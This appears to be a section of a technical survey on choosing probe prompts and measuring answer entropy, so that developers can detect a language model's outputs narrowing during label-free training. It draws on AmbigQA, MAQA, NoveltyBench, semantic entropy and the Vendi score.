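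The model's activations may still encode the ambiguity. A simple classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations scored 0.73 on the same task. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) altered such activations, which weakly shifted the models' judgements of whether a sentence was ambiguous. The shift was larger for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. Low answer entropy therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the alternative readings.

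Clear questions can start with little entropy too. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Across all the models, 95% of the trees were oaks and 95% of the tools were hammers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses. The most varied categories included virtues, reptiles, gemstones and countries, where the top answer made up between 23% and 31%.

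Even those categories need checking on the model being studied, because answers pooled across models can look varied when each model repeats a single answer of its own. Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight runs when asked for a cheese, although most models named cheddar most often. The stage of training also matters. Parikh examined intermediate checkpoints from three open training pipelines and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, moved answers furthest towards the common choice.

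### Which answers can the model reach?

A low starting entropy may mean that a model can produce several valid answers but usually gives one, or that it can produce only one. *What Is a Clarification?* separates these cases by distinguishing the set of all valid answers to a question from the smaller set that a particular model can reach, meaning the valid answers it gives with more than negligible probability.

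Its main example is the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The question is ambiguous regardless of what a model knows, but a model has two correct answers to choose between only if it knows both films. A model that knows only the later film can give only Johansson.

The method finds the reachable answers using clarifications, which are rewrites of a question that settle its meaning. A valid clarification must have exactly one answer, and that answer must also be valid for the original question. Asking who voiced the snake in the 1967 film meets both conditions, but asking who voiced Mowgli meets only the first, because it is a different question. Two clarifications are equivalent if they have the same answer, so each valid answer corresponds to exactly one group of equivalent clarifications.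 It should therefore be possible to go from an answer to a clarification and back.

The procedure tests whether the model can complete that cycle:

1. Ask the model six times to list every plausible answer to the original question, then pool the lists and merge answers that mean the same thing.
2. For each candidate answer, ask the model to rewrite the question so that the candidate is the only right answer, without giving the answer away.
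3. Put each rewritten question to the model ten times, as a new question.
4. Keep the candidate if it is the most frequent response and makes up at least 60% of the ten.

A name the model guessed is likely to fail at the third step, because the model has no stable knowledge to lead it back to the same name. With five candidates, the procedure takes 61 model calls, plus those needed to merge equivalent answers.

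The researchers tested the cycle on 1,000 ambiguous AmbigQA questions. They used the dataset's clarifications for the reference set and counted an answer as reachable if the model gave it at least nine times in ten. They also corrected and completed the annotations for a smaller set of 100 questions, nearly all from AmbigQA. In the table, the first figure in each pair is precision, the percentage of retained answers that belong to the reference set. The second is recall, the percentage of reference answers that the method found.

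| Model | One list, AmbigQA | Full cycle, AmbigQA | Full cycle, corrected set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 / 85 | 49 / 82 | 64 / 80 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 23 / 79 | 48 / 75 | 73 / 74 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37 / 75 | 51 / 71 | 82 / 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 / 61 | 58 / 61 | 81 / 68 |

The cycle gave the smaller models much higher precision than asking once for a list, with little loss of recall. It made almost no difference for GPT-5.5, because that model's lists already contained fewer false answers. The recall figures overstate how well the weaker models did, since recall counts as 100% whenever a model can't reach any valid answer. Precision was much higher on the corrected set, and the researchers attribute much of the gap to errors in AmbigQA.

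On AmbigQA, a method that generates clarifications first and then answers them had better precision and recall than the cycle for both GPT models. However, the researchers tuned that method's threshold separately for each model and dataset, while the cycle used 60% throughout.

### Screening candidate prompts

The cycle identifies the answers a model can reach but doesn't measure how often the model gives them, so a developer choosing probes also has to sample the original question in the ordinary way. The Jungle Book question shows why both checks are needed. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

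| Valid answers the model can reach | Its ordinary answers | Entropy (nats) | Use as a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Holloway 50%, Johansson 50% | 0.69 | Keep |
| Both | Johansson 97%, Holloway 3% | 0.13 | Drop: little entropy to lose |
| Holloway only | Holloway 100% | 0 | Drop: entropy can't fall |
| Holloway only | Holloway 50%, five wrong names 10% each | 1.50 | Drop: a fall may be learning |

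The prompt in the last row has the highest entropy, so a developer choosing prompts by entropy alone would pick it first. But its entropy would fall if the model stopped guessing wrong names. The cycle would probably remove this prompt, because the wrong names should fail the test.

Some false answers will survive, however. A model that firmly believes the wrong actor voiced the snake in 1967 will return to that name every time. To remove such answers, the developer can compare the survivors with the dataset's list of valid answers when building the set. The cycle also misses some reachable answers, but this matters less because it only loses a good prompt, and the datasets have plenty of others.

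Screening needs a fair number of samples per prompt. Richter and Papadakis use a bound to decide when repeated agreement is convincing. If a model gives the same answer k times in a row, then with confidence 1 − δ all other answers have a combined probability of at most ε, provided that k ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε). At 95% confidence, the other answers could still have a combined probability of up to 26% after ten identical answers, and it takes 59 to lower that limit to 5%. A developer who rejects prompts after ten identical answers will therefore discard some whose entropy could still fall.

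The researchers tested the cycle on ambiguous questions, single-answer questions and ambiguous database requests, but not on clear questions with several answers. The same steps should work for those. For "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", the model would need to write one question whose only answer is "Royalists" and another whose only answer is "Parliamentarians". These questions could also serve as single-answer controls because they keep the subject and format of the original.

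### AmbigQA and MAQA as sources of prompts

AmbigQA is the larger of the two datasets, with 14,042 questions, 10,036 of them for training. Just over half of the questions in the development and test portions have more than one answer. The average is 2.1 answers per question including those with only one, so the ambiguous questions average about three. About half of the ambiguous questions have two answers. An even spread over two answers has 0.69 nats of entropy, compared with 1.1 for three. Min and colleagues examined a sample of 100 questions and found many sources of ambiguity. In 39% it was unclear which event the user meant, and in 23% which person or thing. For example, "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" could refer to the father or the son.

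The main weakness is that the answer lists may be incomplete. Workers searched Wikipedia for every answer they could find, but when Min and colleagues compared two workers' lists for the same question, agreement was only 60.8, where 100 is a perfect match. A second group of workers reviewed the development and test questions, but not the training questions. Screening with an incomplete list can reject good prompts because it counts valid answers missing from the list as mistakes.

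Some questions are also wrongly labelled ambiguous. One asks when and where the Winter Olympics began, and the dataset treats the date and the place as alternative answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler error, in which the answers differ only in how specific they are. For example, "Where is the Colosseum?" can be answered with Rome, Italy or Europe, and all three are correct at once. The paper counts a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers conflict under a single reading. Of the 1,679 AmbigQA questions relabelled in the paper, 414 passed this test, and 206 that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous did not. Questions like the one about the Colosseum make poor probes, because a model that settles on "Rome" may only have settled on a level of detail.

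MAQA is smaller, but its questions are clear by design. Of its 2,042 questions, 592 are factual questions adapted from Google searches, with an average of 4.5 valid answers. Another 50 have very long lists of answers, such as the members of the Commonwealth. The rest are 400 mathematics problems, with an average of 6.9 answers, and 1,000 commonsense questions that ask which of several statements are true. An even spread over four or five answers has about 1.5 nats of entropy, roughly twice the maximum for two answers.

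Yang and colleagues found that models spread their probability over these answers. On the factual questions, the probability of the model's top answer fell as the number of valid answers rose, while the total for its top five stayed about the same. Answers to ambiguous questions varied less. When the researchers told Llama-3-8B that a question about the largest religion in Africa had several answers, it produced "Christians" and a misspelling of "Christianity".

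MAQA's published questions ask for complete lists, so each needs rewording to ask for one item. Goloburda and colleagues have already done this for the factual questions, and their single-answer versions provide matched controls. Those 539 pairs are probably the best starting point for a factual probe set, but they still need screening, especially for small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid answer to only 76% of the "name one" questions, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1.

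The mathematics problems are attractive because they resemble typical label-free training material. One asks how many years must pass before a man has between 80 and 100 trees, and 9, 10 and 11 are all correct. A reworded version would ask for one possible value. Nobody has reported how widely models spread their answers to such questions. A model that solves the problem correctly may always give the smallest value.

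Answers that change with time are a problem in both datasets, because AmbigQA and the factual part of MAQA come from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) reports that 18% of the questions in Natural Questions have answers that can change. AmbigQA's workers handled these by listing up to three recent events before January 2018. For "When does the new Family Guy season come out?", the dataset lists dates in 2015, 2016 and 2017 as alternative answers. There is no reason for a current model to spread its answers over those dates, and if it stops giving them, it has become more accurate. Yang and colleagues tried to filter such questions out of MAQA, but AmbigQA still contains many.

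Single-answer controls have the same problem to a lesser extent. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) classes 2.2% of TriviaQA's questions as time-sensitive, and *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* puts the figure at 6%. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) proposes sorting questions by how often their answers are likely to change and whether that rate is stable. For a probe set that has to last through many rounds of training, and perhaps several models, the safest choice is to keep only questions whose answers should never change, such as those about a past war, and exclude questions like those about the latest season of a television series.

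## Random-choice, creative and contested prompts as probes

Factual probes need lists of valid answers, which are laborious to compile and often contain mistakes. A request to flip a fair coin needs no list, because its wording specifies both the possible answers and their probabilities. For creative requests such as "Tell me a riddle," nobody can write down p\*. For contested questions, people disagree even about whether a good model should vary its answers.

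### Coins, dice and random numbers

A fair choice among K options has a target entropy of ln K, which is 0.69 nats for a coin, 1.79 for a die and 2.30 for a whole number from 1 to 10. Because p\*(a) is 1/K for every option, the shortfall has an exact meaning:

ln K − H(p) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p\*(a)).

The right-hand side is a KL divergence between the model and the target, in the opposite direction from the one that defines learning. A monitor can therefore compute this divergence from the model's entropy, without the bounds that other probes need.

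As with factual probes, entropy could also fall because the model stopped giving invalid answers, such as a seven on a six-sided die, but these seem to be rare. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten chance scenarios. Every response was a possible outcome, although the models' probabilities didn't match the true ones.

The bigger difficulty is that many models strongly favour one answer before label-free training begins. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to make several kinds of uniform random choice, 200 times each. The last column below gives the highest entropy its answers could have, given how often it chose its most common answer.

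| Request | Target entropy (nats) | Favourite answer | Highest possible entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | Heads, 85% | 0.42 |
| Number from 1 to 10 | 2.30 | 7, 97% | 0.20 |
| Letter from A to Z | 3.26 | G, 47% | 2.40 |
| Number from 1 to 100 | 4.61 | 42, 78% | 1.54 |

On the second prompt, a developer who started from this model could never see a fall of more than 0.20 nats.

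People have favourite answers too, and models learn from what people write. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites surveys in which 1,770 people were asked for a digit and 28% chose 7. But when the most common answer has a 28% share, entropy is at least 1.26 nats, so imitating people would not lower a model's entropy to 0.20.

### Knowing the odds without following them

Low entropy on a factual question may mean that the model knows only one of the answers. That explanation doesn't work for a coin flip, because models can describe probabilities that they fail to follow. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) tested how well Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could judge and produce biased coin flips. They used Python to generate 100 flips at each of 11 biases, then asked the model whether each set could have come from a coin with a given bias. It reliably rejected the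 wrong biases. When the model produced the flips itself, its sets did much worse on the same test, with too many ones at most biases.

When the request gave only the probability of a one, the model's frequencies missed the stated probabilities by 25 percentage points on average. The best wording gave the probabilities of both outcomes and cut the average error to 12 points. Longer reasoning before each flip did not consistently improve results across models.

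GPT-4o showed the same gap on other distributions. When Jang and colleagues asked it for one draw at a time, the average total variation distance from the target was at least 0.43 with each of the eight prompts they tried. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, the distance was 0.03.

Sampling is therefore a separate skill, and developers can train it. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on requests for one random number from a named distribution, using 24 families of distributions. On 12 families held out of training, including weighted coins, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. One version of the method needed only 189 updates.

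If a model's training includes such requests, its coin flips may stay close to even while its other answers narrow. Baldelli and colleagues did not study label-free training, but their results show that skill at random choice carries over unevenly to other tasks. They sampled 102 everyday requests, such as naming a random city, 100 times each. The share of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49% for Qwen3-14B but fell from 36% to 19% for Llama-3.2-3B. Scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, generally got worse. A steady result on a coin-flip probe is therefore weak evidence about anything except random choice.

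A model can also produce good random numbers by calculating them. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), the strongest models can imitate a pseudo-random number generator step by step or run one as a tool. The probe should therefore require an immediate answer without tools.

### Base models as a starting point

Random-choice probes work much better on base models than on instruction-tuned ones. Ansari calculated the probability of each whole number from 1 to 30 directly, by adding up the probabilities of its usual spellings and requiring the model to stop afterwards. This avoids sampling error but works only if the model answers without reasoning first. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model chose less evenly.

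The target entropy in this test is 3.40 nats. Qwen3-4B-Base, which both Bai and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues used in their label-free runs, had an entropy of 3.26 nats, and its tuned version had 0.11. Entropy can therefore fall through nearly the whole range when a developer starts from the base model, but has almost no room to fall from the tuned one.

The favourite number can also change. Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave 17 most often, but its tuned version gave 15 with 99% probability. Tracking only the share of 17 would have shown a decline while the model was collapsing onto 15.

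Narrowing of this kind also happens outside label-free training. Jang and colleagues measured the open model OLMo-2 after each stage of its development, using five target distributions. The average distance from the target was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after training on preferences between responses, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with an outside check of correctness. The last increase is small and comes from one model, but it means we can't identify the cause from a fall in entropy on these probes alone.

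But learning doesn't have to produce this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code and other text without instructions, and its distance from the target was 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the base model it started from.

Each answer should come from a separate request, and the language should stay the same, because both also affect the entropy. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* that models matched target distributions slightly better when they produced many numbers in one reply. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-k2.5 chose nearly evenly between −10 and 10 when asked in English, but always gave the same number when asked in Chinese.

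### Stories and metaphors

A creative prompt has no known target, so a monitor can only compare the model with an earlier version of itself. The natural baseline is the reference model, but its outputs may not have the ideal amount of variety.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model gave each story one-word labels for eight attributes, including its location, genre and main character's name. The diversity score was the average entropy of these labels. Stories became more varied with model size among the base models, but generally less varied with size among the tuned models.

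They also trained three models of their own, with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters. The scores fell from 8.24, 8.47 and 8.56 before fine-tuning to 6.86, 6.64 and 6.88 afterwards. Some of this drop was probably an improvement, because many of the base models' stories were poor or off topic.

But the models could have improved without losing so much variety. Springer and colleagues trained other models to write a few tags, such as a topic and a location, before each story. During fine-tuning, they excluded the tags from the training loss so the models would keep choosing them as before. The largest of these models scored 8.30 for diversity and solved 36.4% of the GSM8K problems, against 35.4% for the ordinary fine-tuned model.

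In another experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on stories about fewer topics made the model's own stories less varied. Label-free training on mathematics problems includes no stories to copy, so if story diversity falls during such a run, the cause must be something else, possibly a general tendency to give the most likely response.

### Finding creative prompts

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 of the 1,100 prompts in *NoveltyBench* and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. The 100 they wrote cover random choices, facts with several valid answers, creative writing and matters of opinion. The main score is the number of meaningfully different responses in ten attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76, GPT-4o 2.88 and the small model Llama-3.2-1B 6.74.

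Llama-3.2-1B is a hard case for creative probes because much of its variety seems to have come from poor responses. It got 2.81 out of 10 on a second score, which rewards a response only if it is both new and good. The far larger Llama-3.1-405B got 3.39 with only 3.20 different responses. If label-free training moved a model from varied but weak responses towards fewer, better ones, entropy would fall while the writing improved.

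More capable models tend to produce less varied output, but the relationship is weak. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.32 between NoveltyBench scores and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger source of prompts, Infinity-Chat, which has 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations. The researchers sorted the requests into six categories and 17 subcategories and had people check a subset of 100. About 58% ask for creative content. The researchers also sampled 50 responses per request from each model. The average similarity between responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where 1 is identical.

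That figure makes the responses look more uniform than they are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that responses to the same prompt typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. For the prompt "Write a metaphor about time", the researchers had a language model label what each response compared time to. Across 15 models, 80.5% of the 750 responses mentioned a river.

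The prompt about time would make a poor probe because its answers already vary too little to narrow much further. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tried, so other subjects may work better. It is also unclear how often people would choose a river. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Even with labels for ideas, the entropy depends on which responses the monitor counts. In the time experiment, 132 responses offered a menu of several metaphors. The effective number of ideas was 6.23 (an entropy of 1.83 nats) with those responses included, but 1.86 (0.62 nats) with only the responses that settled on one metaphor. If a model stopped offering menus during training, its measured entropy could fall sharply even if the metaphors it preferred stayed the same.

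Short creative answers raise the same problem. NoveltyBench includes a request to name a dappled-grey filly, and GPT-4o's published responses were Silver Mist, Silvermist, Silvermist, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. If only identical strings count as the same name, the entropy is 1.33 nats. Treating Silver Mist and Silvermist as one name lowers it to 0.95, and also grouping the two Luna names lowers it to 0.67. Any of these rules can work if it stays the same for the whole run.

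### Contested questions

For a contested question, the target distribution depends on what a developer wants from the model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes two goals. Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers should match the spread of views in some population, so a question that divides people evenly should have high answer entropy. Under Overton pluralism, each answer should set out all the reasonable views. A model that always does this takes the same position in every answer, so its answer entropy is zero.

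Ordinary fine-tuning moves models from the first pattern towards the second. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 434 questions about controversial topics, sampling each question five times and classifying the answers as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side and averaged 37 words per answer, while the chat model mostly presented both sides, averaged 412 words and was much more consistent between samples.

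A model that starts out evenly split between "yes" and "no" has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Its entropy falls to zero whether it learns to present both sides or locks into "yes", even though the balanced answers give users more information.

Asking for a one-word answer rules out a balanced response, but the starting entropy is often too low. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys while playing people with given demographic traits. They repeated 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, and the answer never changed in 57% of them. Surveys supply a target, but only for the population that took them, and a developer may not want a model's opinions to follow a poll.

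Some controversies also have a right answer. One question in the collection that Lake and colleagues used is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. If a model moves from an even split to a firm "no", it has learned something, even though people still argue about it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) says that high entropy may reflect either real disagreement or unjustified uncertainty. Contested probes should therefore be about values or preferences and involve no factual question that evidence could settle.

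Even answers to questions of preference can be hard to interpret. NoveltyBench asks for the best car to get in 2023. Eight people named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its published responses. Zhang and colleagues note that each person would probably give the same answer if asked again. Whether the model's consistency is a fault depends on whether it should answer like one person or like a group, which they leave open.

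### Deciding where variation is wanted

Jain and colleagues' taxonomy gives a more systematic way to choose. It has eight categories of task, each with its own rule about what may vary:

- **One correct answer:** nothing should vary, so these questions can serve as single-answer controls.
- **Several correct answers and random choices:** the answer itself should vary.
- **Problems with one solution, such as mathematics:** the method may vary, but the final answer should not.
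- **Design problems:** the solution strategy should vary.
- **Encyclopedia questions:** the factual perspective should vary.
- **Creative writing:** elements such as plot, setting and tone should vary.
- **Advice and opinions:** the views should vary.

Under the last rule, the car question should get different answers, which settles the point Zhang and colleagues left open. The third rule suggests another probe, which tracks the variety of methods a model uses on mathematics problems. These problems would closely resemble label-free training material, but a model that converges on one method may have found the best one.

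To test the taxonomy, Jain and colleagues showed 105 pairs of responses to 22 annotators, who marked each pair as the same or different. Half of the annotators used the taxonomy's rules and half used their own judgement. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. Within the groups, annotators agreed on 90% of labels overall, but on only 74% for creative writing. The study left out mathematics because the annotators lacked the background.

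When language models applied the taxonomy's rules, their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with those of people using their own judgement. For the classifier that NoveltyBench uses to group responses, the correlation was only 0.60, and it fell to 0.13 on questions with several correct answers. A developer who uses NoveltyBench's prompts should probably group the responses another way.

The annotators judged whether two responses differed meaningfully, not whether a user would want them to differ. The study therefore supports the taxonomy's definition of variation more strongly than its view of when variation is desirable. That view is hard to dispute for coin flips and factual questions with several answers, but for advice it is a choice about how a model should behave.

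Most of a probe set should therefore be factual and random-choice prompts. The two complement each other because special training in random choice may not carry over to factual answers. Creative and contested prompts can show whether narrowing has spread further, but someone needs to read the responses before drawing a conclusion.

| Kind of prompt | Is the target known? | Starting entropy | Ease of grouping answers | Main false reading |
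|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, several valid answers | The answers are, but their shares are estimates | Varies; needs screening | Usually easy | Dropping wrong answers looks like lock-in |
| Random choice | Yes, from the wording | Near the target in many base models, often very low in tuned ones | Very easy | Trained sampling skill hides narrowing elsewhere |
| Creative | No | Usually higher in base models; varies by prompt | Hard | Dropping poor responses looks like lock-in |
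| Contested, free-form answer | Depends on the developer's goal | Higher in base models than in tuned ones | Moderate, using labels for positions | Learning to present both sides looks like lock-in |
| Contested, fixed options | Only if a survey supplies one | Often low in tuned models | Very easy | A consistent opinion looks like lock-in |

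## Measuring the entropy of answers

Whichever prompts a developer chooses, the monitor has to measure how varied the model's answers are. Token entropy is convenient because training software usually logs it already, but it depends heavily on how the model words its responses.

### Token, whole-response and answer entropy

Token entropy is the average entropy of the next-token distribution, and there are two ways to average it over several responses. *SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages over the positions in each response and then over responses. The other way is to pool the tokens of all responses, which gives a different result when lengths vary. If a 10-token response averages 0.50 nats per token and a 1,000-token response averages 0.05, token entropy is 0.28 by the first method and 0.05 by the second.

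Whole-response entropy treats every distinct text as a separate outcome. By the chain rule, it equals the expected sum of the next-token entropies along a response. Answer entropy treats all responses with the same final answer as one outcome, even if the rest of their text differs.

The table compares the three for invented replies to the fire-triangle question, which asks for one of heat, fuel and oxygen. All entropies are in nats.

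| Replies | Tokens | Token entropy | Whole-response entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three answers equally often, in one fixed sentence | 10 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Always "heat", in eight equally likely wordings | 10 | 0.21 | 2.08 | 0 |
| The three answers in the fixed sentence, then predictable repetition | 100 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| The three answers in the fixed sentence, then a freely worded explanation | 100 | 0.28 | 28.1 | 1.10 |

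If training moved a model from the first row to the second, token entropy would nearly double while the model settled on a single answer. The third row shows the effect of repetition. Each repeated token is easy to predict, so it adds almost nothing to the total entropy but still adds to the token count, lowering the average. This is why a run by He and colleagues that rewarded low token entropy ended in repetitive text.

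In the fourth row, the explanation has 0.3 nats of entropy per token, and its wording accounts for 27 of the response's 28.1 nats. If the model learned to write explanations half as long, whole-response entropy would fall by more than 13 nats without any change in the answers. Dividing by length reduces this problem but makes the measure sensitive to repetition again.

Token entropy and answer entropy also move in opposite directions in some real models. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 responses per mathematics question from models before and after reinforcement learning with checked answers. In ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In DAPO-32B, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Both models became more accurate, which means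 that much of the fall in answer entropy was learning. In the AceReason and Skywork models, both entropies fell. The open model Olmo 3 is another case in which word variety rose while variety of meaning fell.

Low token entropy does not prove that a model's answers agree. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports token entropies below 0.09 for a trained model whose answer entropy on the same mathematics benchmarks was 1.6 or more.

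A result from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, may explain the opposite movements. They show that slightly increasing one token's score lowers the entropy H at that position if the token's probability is above e^(−H), and raises it if the probability is lower. Majority voting rewards every token in a rollout that agrees with the vote, including unusual wordings, so it could make the wording more varied while making the answers less varied.

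Connecting words such as "wait" and "thus" also make token entropy harder to interpret. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) separates the choice of connectives and formatting from the choice of content. In models trained heavily on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model, connectives and formatting were the main source of uncertainty at 26% to 41% of the most uncertain fifth of token positions. A reward for tidy formatting could lower that part of the entropy without making the content less varied. But leaving connectives out of the calculation isn't safe, because "wait" may send the reasoning towards another answer. In one distilled model, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token.

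### From responses to a number

Answer entropy avoids these problems by ignoring everything except the final answer. To measure it at a checkpoint:

1. Sample N responses to each probe in separate requests, with the same temperature, prompt template and length limit every time.
2. Extract the final answer from each response.
3. Group answers that mean the same thing.
4. Calculate each group's share of the N answers and put the shares into the entropy formula.

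Temperature affects the measured entropy because it rescales the model's token scores before the software draws a token. If a model gives four one-token answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1, its answer entropy is 1.28 nats at that temperature and 1.15 nats at temperature 0.6. Temperature 1, with no cut-off for unlikely tokens, is the natural choice because it samples from the model's own distribution.

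Responses with no usable answer need a separate rule. Wu and colleagues count all incomplete responses as one extra answer, which is reasonable for a finished model but risky in a training run. Suppose a base model spreads its answers evenly over the three parts of the fire triangle but fails to follow the answer format 30% of the time. Its entropy is 1.38 nats if failures count as an answer, and it falls to 1.10 once the model learns the format, even though the usable answers are still evenly spread. It is better to log the failure rate separately and keep sampling until there are N usable answers.

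The monitor should also save the shares themselves, because entropy doesn't record which answers hold the probability.

### Fresh reasoning for every sample

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and by the end of that working the answer is nearly fixed. If c is a reasoning trace, the probability of answer a is

p(a) = Σ p(c) · p(a | c),

summed over all the traces the model might write. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, estimate such distributions by sampling new continuations from chosen points in a trace. For a probe, the right point is the very beginning, before any reasoning.

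Suppose half of a model's traces reach the answer "heat" and half reach "fuel", and the model then states the answer it reached 99% of the time and the other answer 1% of the time. Its answer entropy is 0.69 nats. If the developer saved one trace and resampled only the final answer, the measured entropy would be 0.06 nats, and the model would wrongly appear to have locked in.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) measures answer entropy at several points along a model's reasoning traces. The researchers cut the traces off at each point, added a sentence telling the model to conclude, and sampled eight continuations. Entropy fell along the trace and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong.

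Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found the same effect in models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model's confidence in "3 inches" rose as it reasoned, although the correct answer was 2. Reasoning generally made the probabilities of the answer tokens a worse guide to which answers were correct. Agreement among ten complete responses, each with its own reasoning, remained a reliable guide.

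*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that sampling fresh reasoning traces takes a lot of compute. With 200 probes and 16 samples each, a monitor needs 3,200 full traces per checkpoint. Asking the model for an immediate answer takes far less compute, but it could miss narrowing that happens in the reasoning.

### Grouping answers by meaning

For coin flips and short factual answers, a program can group equivalent answers by ignoring capitals and punctuation and looking up alternative names in a list. The developer can write this list when building the probe set. The list doesn't mark answers right or wrong, so the monitoring remains unlabeled.

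Measuring the entropy of sentence-length answers requires judging which ones mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model, or a smaller model trained for the purpose, to decide whether one answer implies another. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, and semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as one answer. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.79 at predicting wrong answers, where 0.50 is chance, and an entropy that treats every wording as different scored 0.69.

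The method can separate answers that don't disagree. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some responses gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups. Of the three responses they print, two give the full date, which makes the entropy 0.64 nats. If training taught the model always to give the full date, entropy would fall to zero even though only the level of detail had changed.

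McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured how common such errors are. They had GPT-4-turbo generate questions with several right answers, such as naming a piece of classical music by Beethoven, and kept 131 after a person checked them. They then collected 100 responses to each from GPT-4o-mini, and a person sorted the responses by meaning. On questions where all the responses meant the same thing, the small model they chose for grouping still put 11% of pairs in different groups, and GPT-4o-mini did so for 20%. If one stray group accounts for all the wrongly separated pairs, the 11% rate adds 0.22 nats to an entropy that should be zero.

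On questions with varied responses, both models matched the person on about 85% of pairs. Clustering by the distance between embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) matched the person on 66% to 82%.

A constant grouping error would largely cancel out between checkpoints, but the error changes if the model's wording changes. To limit this, the developer can save every response and regroup the answers from all checkpoints together, so that the same answer always goes in the same group. The developer should also use a grouping model that will stay available. McCabe and colleagues had to replace the GPT-3.5 model that Farquhar and colleagues had used, because OpenAI was retiring it.

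### Stories and other long responses

Grouping works poorly for long texts, which may agree on some points and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues handle biographies by breaking them into claims and measuring the entropy of each, but that makes little sense for a story. One alternative is to label attributes, as Springer and colleagues did with location and genre. Another is the Vendi score, which measures variety from the similarity between texts without sorting them into groups.

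Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start with a table of similarities between every pair of n texts, where 1 means identical. They divide this matrix by n and take its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which are never negative and add up to one, like probabilities. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The score is an effective number of different texts, ranging from 1 if all n texts are identical to n if none are at all similar. If two of three stories have a similarity of 0.8 and the third is unlike either, the score is 2.35. Treating the two similar stories as identical would give 1.89, and treating all three as completely different would give 3.

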